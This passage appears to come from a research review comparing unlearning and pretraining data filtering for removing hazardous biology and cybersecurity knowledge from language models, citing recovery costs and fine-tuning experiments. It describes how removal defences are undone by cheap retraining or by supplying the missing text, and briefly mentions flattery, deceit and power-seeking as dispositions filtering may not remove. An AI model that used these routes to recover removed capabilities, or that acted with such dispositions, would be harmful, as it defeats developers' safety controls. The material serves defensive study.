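This is a large improvement on the results from 2024, but the test was small. Xiao's team held back a fifth of its questions for testing, probably only about 30, since it filtered them in the same way as Sondej and Yang, whose selection had 144 biology questions. The team didn't test jailbreaks. Outsiders may also find a stronger attack, as Nasr and colleagues did for other published defences.

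Other recent methods have had mixed results. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), retraining recovered less when the researchers calculated the weight changes differently, whichever unlearning objective they used. *BLADE* (2026) did very well on tests of forgetting but did worse when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material, which is an easier attack. The outcome can also depend on which facts the attacker has. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divided the facts into three groups. With one version of its method, retraining on the third group gave a recovery rate of 0.06 on multiple-choice questions about the first group, but retraining on the first group gave a rate of 1.33 on questions about the third.

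### Keeping a subject out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the filtering experiments described here. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted to keep the models from learning information related to biological weapons, such as how researchers modify viruses.

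The filter had two stages. The first kept any document with fewer than two words from a list that another model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Over 90% of the training documents were kept this way. In the second stage, a small classifier read the rest and removed those on the unwanted subject. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed words, which made up 8.4% of the main training text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

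O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Other researchers had usually undone those methods within a few hundred steps. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general ability.

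Harmless fine-tuning matters more for the return of patched behaviours, because developers do it all the time. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned its models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models regained none of the removed knowledge. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions that experts could answer from memory and anyone could answer after reading a particular abstract. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

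The same property would be useful for questions about fever syrup. A model that had never seen a dosing chart could still read the dose from a label, as Anthropic's instruction asks Claude to do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could deliberately use filtering this way, connecting the model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user.

### How hard is filtering to undo?

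Resistance to 305 million tokens of training is weaker than it sounds. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that figure as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien's team accepts that this isn't very many tokens, but thinks good training text may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

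In Maiwald's own experiment, the team, which included AISI researchers, trained models with up to 3 billion weights to predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The missing sequences were easy to find, and fine-tuning on them restored almost all of the lost performance for $47–79. Recovery cost more for larger models.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens out of the training data, so a history article could lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Compared with undoing the unlearning method RMU, undoing the token filter took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning, while undoing the document filter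 took only 1.5 times as many.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. The resulting model, which had about 1 billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

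With filtering alone, the model in that experiment recovered after just 0.1 million tokens, which seems to contradict O'Brien's result. But the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model may learn the vocabulary and style of such papers quickly. O'Brien's team tested models on specific facts. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so we can't be certain that the choice of measure explains the whole discrepancy.

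These follow-up studies all used smaller models than O'Brien's. The largest model, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), had 5 billion weights. As the team scaled up from 50 million weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small elsewhere. Whether this continues in the largest commercial models is unknown. O'Brien's team noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

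### Knowledge and dispositions

Removal may not work on flattery and deceit, because they aren't bodies of knowledge. A model can flatter a user with words it learned from thank-you letters and book reviews. O'Brien and colleagues compared their result with two studies that had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, those filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without special knowledge.

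Sondej and Yang expect a similar problem for unlearning. CIR treats patterns common to many texts as irrelevant to the fact it is removing. The patterns behind deceptiveness or a desire for power may also be common, so CIR would leave them in place. Deeb and Roger's test has a related limit. It needs separate facts that don't reveal one another, and a skill such as programming, let alone a habit, is hard to divide that way.

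All of this is indirect evidence. None of these experiments tried to remove flattery or deceit, so they can't show that it is impossible.

### Skills that defenders also need

Removing a model's medical knowledge also damages its knowledge of biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the loss on correct answers rose by 4.09 for medical questions, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects. Most of the damage was to medicine, as intended, but some of the damage to biology would be noticeable to a student using the model for that subject.

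A hospital or a network defender may need exactly the knowledge that a developer wants to keep from attackers. Roland and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, designed a model with removable parts for this reason. Each layer has a core and several small modules, and its output is

core(x) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(x),

where x is the layer's input and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Switching the module off gave nearly the same result as filtering. One training run produced five versions of the model with different knowledge, while filtering would have needed five runs.

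With removable modules, Anthropic could in principle take the riskier skills out of Fable 5, the public version of its model, instead of relying on classifiers to block them. But Roland and colleagues say a clean separation may be impossible when a harmful skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. They trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and included ordinary code in the core's training data. A strong programmer can find security holes without having read those papers, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that ability the model would keep without the module.

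### What a model can work out for itself

Filters miss some text, and models can learn from very little. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Roland and colleagues tested a much leakier filter by leaving half of their training text unlabelled. The filtered model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training. With removable modules, the figure was 60%, apparently because the unlabelled text on a subject also tended to update that subject's module.

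A model may also infer what was left out of its training data. Maiwald's filtered models were trained without viral proteins, yet they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They improved about 36% as much as unfiltered models did (95% confidence interval 13–60%), so the gap between the two widened with size. General knowledge of proteins evidently carries over to viruses to some extent.

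These experiments didn't test how far a model could get by reasoning at length, searching the web or running its own experiments. A leading commercial model can do much more of this than the models tested, so the results may overstate how well filtering would work on it.

### Removal compared with patching

Unlearning can be as quick as a patch. Sondej and Yang's method took less than three seconds per fact on one graphics processor, so removing 112 facts took about five minutes. Removing a whole dangerous field would mean unlearning far more facts, which experts would first have to write down. The work might also have to be repeated in several languages. When Sondej and Yang compared weight changes, the change for the capital of France carried over about half as strongly to German and Spanish, but only 16% as strongly to Russian and 4% to Portuguese.

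Filtering requires another pretraining run, which takes weeks or months, unless the developer is about to train a new model anyway. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested an intermediate approach, training a new model from random weights to imitate one that had been through unlearning. This took as many training steps as the original pretraining.

| Change | Time and cost | What can undo or get around it |
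|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | Hours, at little cost | New wordings, or a product that doesn't use the prompt |
| Retrained classifier | About a day to several weeks | New kinds of attack |
| Unlearning | Minutes for about 100 facts | With most methods, brief retraining; with the best, little so far in small tests |
| Filtering before pretraining | Under 1% extra computing, but only in a new model | Longer retraining on the subject, or information in the prompt |

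How durable a removal must be depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs its own model can stop outsiders from retraining it, so the main risk is that the company's own later fine-tuning will bring a removed capability back. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and its developer has to remove any unwanted capabilities before release.
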